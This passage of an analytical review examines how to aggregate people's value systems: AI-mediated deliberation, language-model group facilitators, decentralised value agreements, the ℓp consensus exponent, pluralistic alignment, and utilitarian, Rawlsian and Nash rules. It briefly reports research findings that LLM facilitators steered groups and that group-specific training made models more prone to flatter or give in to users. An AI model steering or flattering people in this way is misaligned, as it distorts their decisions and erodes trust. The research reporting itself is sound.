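Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To check that participants weren't simply favouring the later version, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked these below the statements that used the critiques.

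Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and it rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Mediation therefore did more than exposure to other views, but the comparison doesn't show that it works better than conversation, since those participants could not reply to each other. The AI may not account for all of the convergence, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won.

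Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Although the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, people's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Endorsing a statement is also different from sharing a value system. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. Each round also aggregates predicted rankings in a single step. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the system, reports that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

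### Language models as moderators

More recent experiments put a language model into a live group chat. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event, with the relevant facts divided among the members. Groups shared more information when GPT-4o acted as facilitator, mainly because it drew out the least engaged members. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gave 138 groups of three a similar task, in which they chose a job candidate. Groups with a facilitator exchanged more messages signalling agreement, and members revealed more about the best candidate when the model addressed the whole group.

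Both tasks had a correct answer that people could find by pooling what they knew, but disagreements about values often don't. The charity experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) are closer to such disagreements, because 879 participants had to agree on how to divide real donations. LLM facilitation did not significantly improve consensus in either study. It measurably steered the groups and left participation as unequal as before, yet participants preferred it. Participants' preference for a moderator is therefore weak evidence that it helped them agree or left the decision to them.

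### Revision or a single calculation

Anyone with the same data, exponent and tie-breaking rule can reproduce a formula's result, while the result of a discussion depends on who takes part and what they say. Still, deliberation need not be arbitrary. Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

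Calculation is also faster than deliberation if someone has already estimated everyone's value system. These estimates require a lot of data, and Abia and colleagues suggest that deliberation may be cheaper for a small government that lacks it. But deliberation can be extremely slow. The essay on AI mediation describes a public consultation in the United States on who should receive donated kidneys. The consultation took 20 years and many rounds of feedback to produce a widely praised formula that weighs ten variables.

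The kidney case also supports the legitimacy of revision, because patients and doctors helped decide what the formula should count. An AI mediator has a weaker claim to legitimacy if participants cannot see why it chose one wording over another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues concede that private exchanges with a machine give people little opportunity to build such relationships.

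Scale is the hardest problem for deliberation. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including many people, giving them equal influence and having them think carefully. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer language models could process a thousand opinions at once, but they tested groups of no more than five. Even a system that could handle a whole city would reflect the views of only the residents who took part. If those residents are as few and as wealthy as voters in participatory budgeting tend to be, the discussion will reproduce the bias that a consensus value system was supposed to correct.

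## Several agreements instead of one consensus

In a divided group, a single value system may describe nobody. Suppose fifty residents give safety a weight of 0.1 and fifty others give it 0.9. The mean and the midpoint are both 0.5, which is 0.4 away from every resident's weight. The median doesn't help, because every value from 0.1 to 0.9 has the same total distance from the residents' weights. Liscio and colleagues warned in 2023 that people may cluster around several consensuses, and that a single one might then represent none of them.

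### Decentralised value agreements

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues form their groups using each person's judgement matrix, value weights and two confidence bounds. These bounds limit how far an agreement may be from that person's judgements and weights.

A utility function measures how much a person loses as the group's figures move away from their own. For value weights it is

uᵢ(x) = −Σᵥ [ (x(v) − xᵢ(v)) / (1 − xᵢ(v)) ]²

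where xᵢ(v) is the weight that person i gives to value v and x(v) is the group's weight. The highest possible utility is zero, when the group's weights equal the person's own. Judgements have a similar function, in which each gap is divided by 1 minus the person's weight on the value concerned. People therefore lose more when the group departs from them on something they care about. Two of the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing both score the car 3 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group settles on a score of 5, the first loses (2/0.4)² = 25 and the second (2/0.7)² = 8.2.

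Everyone starts from their own value system and revises it in rounds:

xᵢ(t + 1) = P[ xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + α(t) ∇uᵢ(xᵢ(t)) ]

The sum runs over the people linked to person i, and ε is a small constant. The sum pulls each person towards those they are linked to, as in DeGroot's model. The last term pulls them back towards their original position, since ∇uᵢ is the direction in which their utility rises fastest. P replaces an invalid result with the nearest valid one, so that the weights still sum to one. The step size α(t) shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. Linked people therefore end up at the same position, and the pulls towards their original positions make it the one with the highest total utility for the group. Judgement matrices follow the same rule.

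Two people are linked only while their current judgements and weights are both closer together than the smaller of their two bounds. The program checks this after every round, so links can break and new ones can form. Once the links stop changing, each connected set of people is a group.

In the camera example, suppose all five stakeholders accept a difference of up to 0.15 in the weight on safety. A links to B, B to C, and C to D, but E is 0.5 away from D and stays alone. With small steps, A to D converge on a weight of about 0.15, well below their mean of 0.25. This is because A gives privacy a weight of 0.9, so the formula divides A's gap on privacy by 0.1 before squaring it, which gives A about eleven times D's influence. The utility function therefore works like a set of social influence weights that nobody chose and that favour people with extreme priorities.

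D ends up 0.25 away from their original weight, despite a bound of 0.15. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define the problem so that every member must find the group's value system acceptable, but their update rule compares people's current positions only with each other, not with their original positions, so a chain of small differences can carry someone past their own limit. Also checking against the original positions would prevent this. They also say that the bounds implement minimal decision divergence, but the bounds limit differences in judgements and weights, not in decisions.

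### Dutch residents and European countries

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the two surveys that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used for the ℓp method, this time with 876 residents in the Dutch data. They tried bounds equal to the first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum of the distances between pairs of participants.

| Confidence bound | Dutch groups | Average distance between members' judgements | European groups | Average distance between members' judgements |
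|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | not needed | – |

The European results show the effect of chains. Setting the bound at the third quartile put every country in one group, even though a quarter of all pairs of countries are, by definition, further apart than that.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues ranked the six energy options for the eight Dutch groups with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to the best score on every value and far from the worst.

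| Group | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | residents generate their own energy | large-scale generation in a few places |
| 2 | the market decides | municipality leads; residents generate their own energy |
| 3 | supplying the rest of the Netherlands | municipality leads; residents generate their own; market decides; large-scale generation |
| 4 | municipality leads; large-scale generation; storage; supplying the Netherlands | residents generate their own energy |
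| 5 | municipality leads; residents generate their own energy | the market decides |
| 6 | large-scale generation; storage | supplying the rest of the Netherlands |
| 7 | the market decides | municipality leads; large-scale generation; storage |
| 8 | supplying the rest of the Netherlands | residents generate their own energy |

Counting ties, every option ranks first in some group and last in another, which is a good argument against announcing one ranking as the view of the municipality. The rankings are indirect, though, because the survey's judgements record only whether a value is relevant to an option. The published tables also omit group sizes, so readers can't tell whether many residents or only a few hold an opposing ranking.

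With the median bound, the European countries split into a mainly Western group that leans towards permissiveness and a mainly Eastern group, including Italy and Portugal, that leans towards religiosity. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the more religious group judges both divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples more favourably, but the country figures published in 2022 contradict this. In 17 of those 34 countries, most people call religion important. The table compares the two groups' agreed judgements with the averages for these 17 countries and for the other 17.

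| | Homosexual parenthood, by religiosity | Homosexual parenthood, by permissiveness | Divorce, by religiosity | Divorce, by permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 more religious countries | −0.51 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Group labelled permissive | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| 17 less religious countries | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Group labelled religious | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

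The labels on the two sets of judgements have almost certainly been swapped. The groups themselves look right.

### Whether more groups are better

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report substantially higher individual utilities than under the ℓp method. Part of this improvement is guaranteed, because splitting a group can never lower its best total utility. Each part could keep the old value system and may find a better one. In the camera example, the squared gaps between the five weights on safety and their mean add up to 0.388. If E leaves and the others use their own mean, the total falls to 0.05, and if everyone stays alone, it falls to zero.

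E's utility is then perfect, but only because E is alone in a group. Many of the 45 Dutch groups at the tightest bound also consist of a single resident. A person whom no group would accept therefore gets the same score as someone who is completely satisfied.

The measure used in the comparison also favours the new method. The utilities are weighted squared gaps, which the decentralised method is designed to keep small. The two ℓp solutions it is compared with, at p = 1 and p = ∞, minimise other quantities. The comparison omits the solution at p = 2, which would have been the natural comparison because it also minimises squared gaps.

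Comparing the method with its own single-group result is a better test of having several agreements, because the utility functions and the update rule stay the same. On the Dutch judgements, the range of utilities is similar at every bound, although more residents score near the top when the bounds are tight. The value weights improve more clearly. There is a gain, but it is less impressive than the comparison with the ℓp method suggests, and splitting residents into groups guarantees part of it.

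Nobody in either survey said how far they would concede. The bounds on concessions came from the data and were the same for everyone, so the experiments don't show which agreements people would accept. Every participant could also find every other participant, so the experiments didn't test the supposed privacy advantage of sharing data only with neighbours.

A fair evaluation needs to charge something for each extra group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who also learn one value system per group, measure two things. Representativeness, R, is the average share of comparisons between options on which people agree with their group's value system. Conciseness, C, is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly duplicates. Their method looks for the grouping that minimises

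(1 − R) / (1 + C)

In a simulation with 15 firefighters who held five different value systems, the method found four or five groups, with R = 0.968 and C = 0.049. An earlier version had R = 0.915 and C = 0.163. The scores are about 0.03 for the newer version and 0.07 for the earlier one. Their denominators are close (1.05 and 1.16), so nearly all of the difference comes from R, and the penalty for redundant groups is weak. In a second simulation, with 28 agents and 14 value systems, the method needed only four to six groups to reach a representativeness of 0.91. This is encouraging, but the agents were artificial and the method assumes that everyone nearly agrees on what the values mean.

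### Leaving out the disputed values

A group can also keep a single consensus that covers only the values its members can reconcile. Abia and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how much people's judgements based on a value may vary, and leaving out any value for which they vary more.

The omission can still favour one side. Suppose the two people who disagree about guns both give security a weight of 0.6, liberty 0.3 and cost 0.1. On security, one scores a norm permitting gun ownership at +0.8 and the other at −0.8, but both score it at +0.5 on liberty and −0.2 on cost. Their total scores for the norm are +0.61 and −0.35. The security scores have a variance of 0.64, so the consensus leaves out security, and liberty and cost get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The norm then scores +0.33, which favours the supporter of gun ownership, because the consensus leaves out the value that both people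 consider most important.

A partial consensus is much safer when the disputed value has little to do with the decision, such as when the same two people are choosing a bus route.

### Giving each value system a share

Proportional representation keeps several value systems and gives each one influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If the five stakeholders had €10,000 to spend on their building, the agreement among A to D would govern €8,000 and E's value system €2,000. This method requires something divisible, such as money or a long series of decisions. For a single yes-or-no decision, a lottery could give E one chance in five of deciding, but one side would still lose completely.

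The shares depend on how the groups are defined. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) discusses the same issue for AI systems that combine several perspectives. Weighting by population gives each view its true share only if the groups cover everyone without overlapping. Equal weights are more sensitive to the grouping, because splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even if nobody changes their mind. If the 45 Dutch groups had equal weights, the one large group would count as much as a single resident who had joined no group. Other weights may still be reasonable to protect minorities, but no weights can help people whose view is missing from the list.

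### Three forms of pluralism in language models

The same choice arises for language models when users disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society regards as acceptable, sets out the main positions in one answer: expand, expand with exemptions, or keep the current access. A steerable model answers from a perspective it is asked to adopt, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in the population do, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

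Models have done poorly on Overton pluralism. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a representative US sample of 1,208 people about eight models' answers to 60 questions. On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with claims people made in open discussions. Coverage fell when the user's own belief was revealed, even though the user might have benefited from seeing other views.

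However, covering more views doesn't always make an answer a better compromise. A model can raise its score by adding views, so Wu and Bodhwani also want to know what share of the listed views have real support. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that including one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the answer, and that long answers are harder to read.

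Steering models towards different groups' values comes closest to having several agreements, since each group could get a model that follows its own value system. Evidence that this works is mixed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tried to steer reward models, which score other models' answers during training, towards 180 demographic groups and found almost no statistically significant effects. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had more success with language models. It used 5% of the survey data to build a value profile for each of 22 demographic groups. On most dimensions, models given these profiles predicted the groups' most common answers better than models given only the group's name. This supports describing people by their value systems rather than by demographic labels.

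In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), four small open models received the same amount of training for each of 13 groups, but some groups gained more than others. Training also changed how readily the models flattered or gave in to users, and the changes differed between groups. Each group was represented by its most common answer, so disagreement within the group disappeared, which repeats the problem of a single consensus on a smaller scale.

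Distributional pluralism keeps the disagreement, but matching a population's overall frequencies isn't enough to represent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model matches the population's overall 50% and gets both groups wrong. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), it is unclear whether asking a model to play a member of a group captures the diversity of real people or only surface associations with the group's label.

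### Decisions that bind everyone

Supporters of a single consensus can reply that many decisions have to be the same for everyone. A corridor either has cameras or it doesn't, and a municipality with eight energy rankings still has to adopt one policy. Wu and Bodhwani, who want AI systems to preserve disagreement, accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must finally choose an action. Participatory budgets also bind residents who never vote. Abia and colleagues cite a method by Serramia and others that requires a single value system for the whole society and combines it with participants' votes. The resulting budget largely satisfied both participants and non-participants.

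On such decisions, several agreements only postpone the choice. Suppose A to D settle on their mean weight on safety, 0.25, and E keeps 0.9. The camera norm is acceptable only if the weight is above 0.4, so the two groups disagree. Weighting the groups by size gives (4 × 0.25 + 0.9)/5 = 0.38, which is the mean of all five stakeholders, so grouping them changes nothing. Weighting the groups equally gives 0.575, and the cameras are installed. With equal weighting, the outcome depends on the number of groups, which depends on the confidence bounds.

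This reply seems right to me for decisions that really are shared. The groups can't replace the final choice in those cases, but they can help a council see which positions it has to reconcile, and that may lead it to a better proposal, such as a camera at the entrance only.

Other decisions can differ by group. The four friends can travel in separate cars unless they want to travel together. Each user of an AI assistant can have it follow their own priorities in private matters, but its developer still has to choose one default for users who never change the settings and one set of limits on what users may ask for.

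Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if one group has a large majority in each. This is sensible, but the method groups people by their values rather than by where they live, so some areas may not have such a majority. Varying policy by area also suits some options better than others. One village can generate its own energy while the next leaves energy to the market, but whether the municipality becomes an energy supplier for the whole country is a decision for all its residents.

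The European groups illustrate the same division. Each country already writes its own divorce law, so it doesn't need a consensus with the rest of Europe, or even with similar countries. But a rule requiring countries to recognise each other's divorces would bind both groups.

People may also disagree about which kind of decision they are facing. E could argue that a camera outside E's own door is a private matter, and A could reply that it films everyone who walks past. The residents need one answer to that question before groups can make their own agreements.

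## What the exponent p decides

Anyone who uses the ℓp method to get a single answer for a group has to choose p. Lera-Leri and colleagues used two surveys, the European Values Study and the Dutch energy consultation, to test how much this choice matters. In the European data, changing p can change which value comes first. In the Dutch data, p = 1 and p = ∞ both produce a judgement matrix that is useless for choosing an energy policy.

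### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

The European survey asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who are religious. The religious respondents' answers determine the country's judgements according to religiosity, and the other respondents' answers determine its judgements according to permissiveness.

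Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated the consensus once with every country weighted equally and once with countries weighted by population. Religiosity comes first if its figure is above 0.5.

| Exponent p | Preference for religiosity, equal influence | Preference for religiosity, by population | Homosexual parenthood by religiosity, by population | Homosexual parenthood by permissiveness, by population |
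|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

With population weights, permissiveness ranks first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity ranks first from p = 3 onward. The judgements of homosexual parenthood also change, from positive under both values at p = 1 to negative under both at p = ∞. The judgements of divorce stay positive throughout.

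Germany, France and Great Britain all prefer permissiveness, and their large populations pull the p = 1 consensus down to 0.444. As p rises, the consensus depends less on these countries and more on those with the most extreme values. At p = ∞, the egalitarian case, it is the midpoint between Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. Those two countries have about 15 million of the 687 million people in the study, or 2%.

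Lera-Leri and colleagues write that from p = 3 the results follow the same trend with and without population weights. This holds for the order of the values, but not for every judgement. At p = 3, the score for homosexual parenthood under permissiveness is −0.029 with equal influence and +0.015 with population weights.

At p = ∞ the 2022 study by Lera-Leri and colleagues reports the same preferences as the 2024 one but different judgements, because many answers tie. The country figures give the full range of optimal values for each judgement:

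| Judgement | Optimal values at p = ∞ | Published in 2022 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual parenthood, by permissiveness | −0.075 only | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Homosexual parenthood, by religiosity | −0.235 to −0.055 | −0.158 | −0.148 |
| Divorce, by religiosity | −0.215 to 0.275 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Divorce, by permissiveness | −0.015 to 0.325 | 0.234 | 0.159 |

Rounding in the country figures explains the difference between −0.075 and −0.077.

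### Energy policy in the Netherlands

For the Dutch study, Lera-Leri and colleagues gave 795 residents equal influence and calculated each value's consensus position in the ranking:

| Exponent p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
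| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Positions within 0.05 of each other count as tied. Cost-effectiveness ties with nature for first place at p = 1, leads alone from p = 2 to p = 10, and ties with every other value at p = ∞. At p = ∞, if one resident ranks a value first and another ranks it last, its position is the midpoint, 3, however the other 793 residents rank it.

The residents' judgement matrices contain only ones and zeros. Let s be the share of residents who consider a value relevant to an option. The consensus entry x minimises s(1 − x)ᵖ + (1 − s)xᵖ, and for p above 1 this gives

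x / (1 − x) = [s / (1 − s)]^(1/(p − 1))

At p = 2 the entry is simply the share s. As p grows, the power on the right shrinks to zero, so the right-hand side approaches 1 and x approaches 0.5 for any share strictly between 0 and 1. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, so x goes to 0 if s is below one half. Two entries for the value of leadership show how fast this happens:

| Exponent p | Municipality takes the lead (relevant for 45.2%) | Supplying the rest of the Netherlands (relevant for 0.4%) |
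|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.351 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 45.2% is the highest share in the matrix, so at p = 1 all thirty entries are zero. Every entry had at least one resident on each side, so at p = ∞ all thirty are 0.5. With either matrix, all six options score the same, so the municipality has no basis for choosing between them.

The problem at p = 1 comes partly from the data. Residents gave only a few reasons each, so most of their entries were zero, and the median of mostly zeros is zero. Graded judgements would suit p = 1 much better. The problem at p = ∞ is harder to fix. A program inferred these entries from residents' choices and written reasons, and if it wrongly marks a value as relevant for one resident out of 795, the consensus entry can move from 0 to 0.5.

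### Transition points and limit points

To help decision-makers choose an exponent, Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how far each consensus is from those at p = 1 and p = ∞. The two distances are equal at an exponent called the transition point. The researchers call lower exponents utilitarian and higher ones egalitarian. Beyond a second threshold, the limit point, they consider the consensus fully egalitarian.

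| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | about 3 | 13 |
| Dutch judgements | about 3 | 15 |
| European preferences, by population | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements, by population | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

In the camera example the transition point is about 2.2, where the consensus weight on safety is 0.40, halfway between 0.30 and 0.50.

The two calculations that make up a value system, one for judgements and one for preferences, can have different transition points. An exponent below both points is utilitarian throughout, one above both is egalitarian throughout, and one between them is utilitarian for one calculation and egalitarian for the other. In the 2022 study, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that with population weights, p = 2.5 was egalitarian for the European judgements but slightly utilitarian for the preferences. They therefore advise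 decision-makers to plot the distances for both calculations.

The limit point is less reliable. In 2022 it depended on how close the consensus was to the one at p = ∞, a sensible test. In the 2024 paper, it depends instead on whether raising p by one still reduces the minimised distance Uₚ by more than a small percentage. But doubling everybody's influence weight multiplies Uₚ by 2^(1/p), so it can move this limit point without changing the consensus at any exponent.

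The new test also accepts rankings that are not egalitarian. For example, when the Dutch positions are extrapolated to the limit point, p = 13, cost-effectiveness is still about 0.11 ahead of nature. That is twice the margin within which two values count as tied, whereas the p = ∞ consensus ranks all five values equally.

Even if a transition point is sound, it only shows where a consensus lies between two extremes. In the Dutch judgements both extremes are useless, so knowing that p = 3 lies halfway between them doesn't help the municipality much.

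### The cost of a smaller largest gap

Lera-Leri and colleagues also examine the residuals, which are the gaps between each person's figures and the consensus. Raising p reduces the largest gap and increases the average one, and they advise decision-makers to weigh the two changes against each other. This is the better part of their guidance, because the trade-off varies so much:

| Data | Largest gap, p = 1 | Largest gap, p = ∞ | Change in the mean gap |
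|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | 3.0 | 2.0 | up 8% |
| Dutch judgements | 1.0 | 0.5 | from 0.09 to 0.5 |
| European preferences, equal influence | 0.44 | 0.36 | up 3% |

The European row follows from the published country figures. As p rises, the largest gap in that row shrinks considerably, while the average country's gap barely grows. For the Dutch judgements, the gap grows for nearly everyone. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the rise in the Dutch mean gap as sevenfold, but their table of averages implies a mean gap of 0.093 at p = 1, which makes the rise a little over fivefold.

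A high cost can also be an accident of ties. Salas-Molina and colleagues worked with the comparisons that seven recreationists made between five criteria for the Lycksele forest plan. They computed the consensus for single exponents and for mixtures of rescaled distances:

| Exponents | Largest gap | Mean gap | Variance of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
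| ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 |
| 1 and ∞ | 4.00 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| 2 and ∞ | 4.00 | 1.21 | 1.45 |

The mean gap triples from p = 1 to p = ∞, but almost all of that increase comes from the solver rather than from fairness. Many consensuses have a largest gap of 4, and the solver returned one with a higher mean gap than necessary. The mixture of p = 1 and p = ∞ has the same largest gap and a mean gap of only 1.13.

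Leximin is another way to break such ties. It minimises the largest gap, then the second largest, and so on. When nothing links the entries, it also gives the midpoints that finite-p solutions approach.

When stakeholders each choose their own exponent, Salas-Molina and colleagues would weight each exponent, if necessary, by its number of supporters. This still leaves an ethical choice about how to combine the exponents. Their formula adds up the rescaled distances, which is how a utilitarian would settle a dispute between utilitarians and egalitarians. They concede that exponents other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. In their data, every p from 3 upwards gave much the same result as p = ∞, but the Dutch rankings show that this is not a general rule.

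### Is p = 1 utilitarian?

Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism judges a society by the total welfare of its members. Salas-Molina and colleagues connect this to p = 1 by putting a minus sign in front of the distance and treating the result as a utility. (González-Pachón and Romero add a third principle, named after Marx, which requires everyone's gap to be equal. Usually no consensus satisfies it, so Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out.)

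The connection holds if a person's loss grows in proportion to the gap. If it grows with the square of the gap instead, being 0.4 away from the consensus is four times as bad as being 0.2 away. The mean then gives the smallest total loss, so a utilitarian should choose p = 2. The p = 2 consensus can therefore come from a utilitarian who thinks losses grow with the square of the gap, or from someone who dislikes inequality and thinks losses are proportional to the gap. Opinion surveys cannot settle which description is right because they do not measure how much people mind a gap.

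For value weights, there is a stronger reason to call the mean utilitarian. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) models each stakeholder's utility from an outcome as a weighted sum of the outcome's features. Scoring an outcome with the mean weights then gives the average of the stakeholders' scores, so choosing the highest-scoring outcome maximises total utility. Choosing by the median weights does not generally maximise it. The result depends on how one puts people's utilities on a common scale. The paper scales each person's weights so that their squares sum to one, which would change the camera consensus from 0.38 to 0.375.

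The standard argument for adding up utilities is a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the usual axioms for rational choice under risk. Society must also treat people alike and be indifferent between two prospects if every individual is. Under these conditions, social welfare has to be the sum of individual utilities. These are the utilities people attach to outcomes and to gambles over them, so the theorem supports adding up distances between opinions only if distance measures utility in this sense.

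Defenders of the label can answer that a consensus value system may have to guide decisions nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can calculate utilities without a list of outcomes, and distance is a reasonable stand-in for future dissatisfaction. Setting p = 1 then gives every unit of dissatisfaction the same importance, whoever bears it. Salas-Molina and colleagues likewise explain the principle as giving a unit of welfare the same social value in a well-off group as in a disadvantaged one.

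### Who counts as worst-off at p = ∞

John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. He identified them by their share of what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, whereas the ℓp method at p = ∞ identifies them by their opinions. Even if E owns the penthouse and C rents the basement, E and A set the consensus and C has no influence on it.

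Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the Rawlsian principle with a city that can build either a car park or a bike lane. Most residents drive, so the car park brings the most welfare, but cyclists are worse off and the lane would help them. This is a fair example of Rawls's idea, but it identifies the worst off by how badly the streets serve them. A driver who wants every bike lane removed may be as far from the consensus as any cyclist, and p = ∞ would give that driver the same protection.

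Abia and colleagues recommend p = ∞ when a minority needs more influence. For instance, replacing stairs with ramps matters a great deal to the few people who use wheelchairs, but would probably not win a vote. They recommend p = 1 when an organiser wants outliers to have less influence, such as a small group trying to sabotage a participatory budget. Distance alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of minority, so someone has to decide which kind is present before choosing p.

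They also suggest that some intermediate p could correct for the low participation of poorer residents. This would work only if poorer residents hold the more distant opinions. If their views are moderate, a higher p reduces their influence. Giving poorer residents a larger social influence weight is a more direct remedy.

The egalitarian label makes more sense if it refers to representation. People who have to live under official priorities they reject are at a disadvantage, even if they are rich, and p = ∞ keeps the worst such disadvantage as small as possible. That aim is egalitarian, but it is Rawlsian only in a loose sense.

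### The largest entry or the whole person

Even as a measure of representation, the formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues can miss the person whom the consensus represents worst, because at p = ∞ it considers only the largest single entry. The personwise formula of Abia and colleagues, with the exponent on each person's whole distance, avoids this:

[ Σᵢ d(S, Tᵢ)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here d can be any distance between two value systems, such as the sum of the gaps between their entries. With that distance, the consensus is the same as under the entrywise formula when p = 1, but it can differ when p is higher.

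Suppose four people judge three norms by safety. One person scores all three at +1. Each of the others scores a different norm at −1 and the remaining two at 0. Every norm then has the scores +1, 0, 0 and −1, so its entrywise consensus is 0 at every exponent. The personwise consensus at p = ∞ is 0.33 for each norm.

| Version | Consensus score of each norm | Total gap of the supporter | Total gap of each opponent |
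|---|---|---|---|
| Entrywise | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Personwise | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |

Under the entrywise version, the supporter is three times as far from the consensus as anyone else. The formula does not correct this because it depends only on each person's largest single gap, which is 1 for everyone.

Salas-Molina and colleagues define the "Rawlsian" solution by the largest single gap, but their linear program for computing it limits each person's total.

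The entrywise version avoids two problems with totals. In a total, many small agreements can outweigh one intolerable judgement, which is wrong if the entry concerns something the person could never accept. A total also depends on how finely the list is divided, since splitting a norm into two nearly identical ones counts a disagreement twice.

Neither version covers a person's entire value system if the method combines judgements and preferences separately. In the European data, Azerbaijan and Iceland disagree most in judgements, while Georgia and Czechia are the extremes in preferences, so the two halves of the egalitarian consensus protect different countries.

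### The Nash product and what people prefer

The Nash product, a rule economists have long used, lies between the sum and the minimum. It multiplies people's utilities and picks the option with the largest result. A very low utility greatly reduces the product, so the rule favours balanced outcomes, but everyone's utility still affects the result. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) uses a formula from the economist Hervé Moulin in which a single parameter measures aversion to inequality. The formula gives the sum when the parameter is 0, the Nash product at 1 and the minimum at ∞.

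The Nash product also avoids one problem with distances. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which option wins, so nobody gains influence by using a wider scale. But the rule needs a zero point, and the result depends on where it is set. If each stakeholder's utility in the camera example is 1 minus the gap, the product is largest at a safety weight of about 0.32. If utility is 0.7 minus the gap, so that a gap of 0.7 is worth nothing, the product is largest at 0.40.

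Philosophers have mostly defended these rules by intuition. Rawls and Harsanyi asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose the highest expected utility, and Rawls that they would choose the best outcome for the worst-off. Moore and colleagues instead asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1, $101 and $101 for the three groups, and another by $51 for each. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

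When the Nash product and the utilitarian sum selected different proposals, participants strongly favoured the Nash product. With charts, they chose its proposal in 67% to 76% of responses and the utilitarian one in 11% to 18%. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. They also preferred the Nash product to the Rawlsian minimum and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. Earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and others, which Moore and colleagues review, found that people prefer the utilitarian answer to the Rawlsian minimum.

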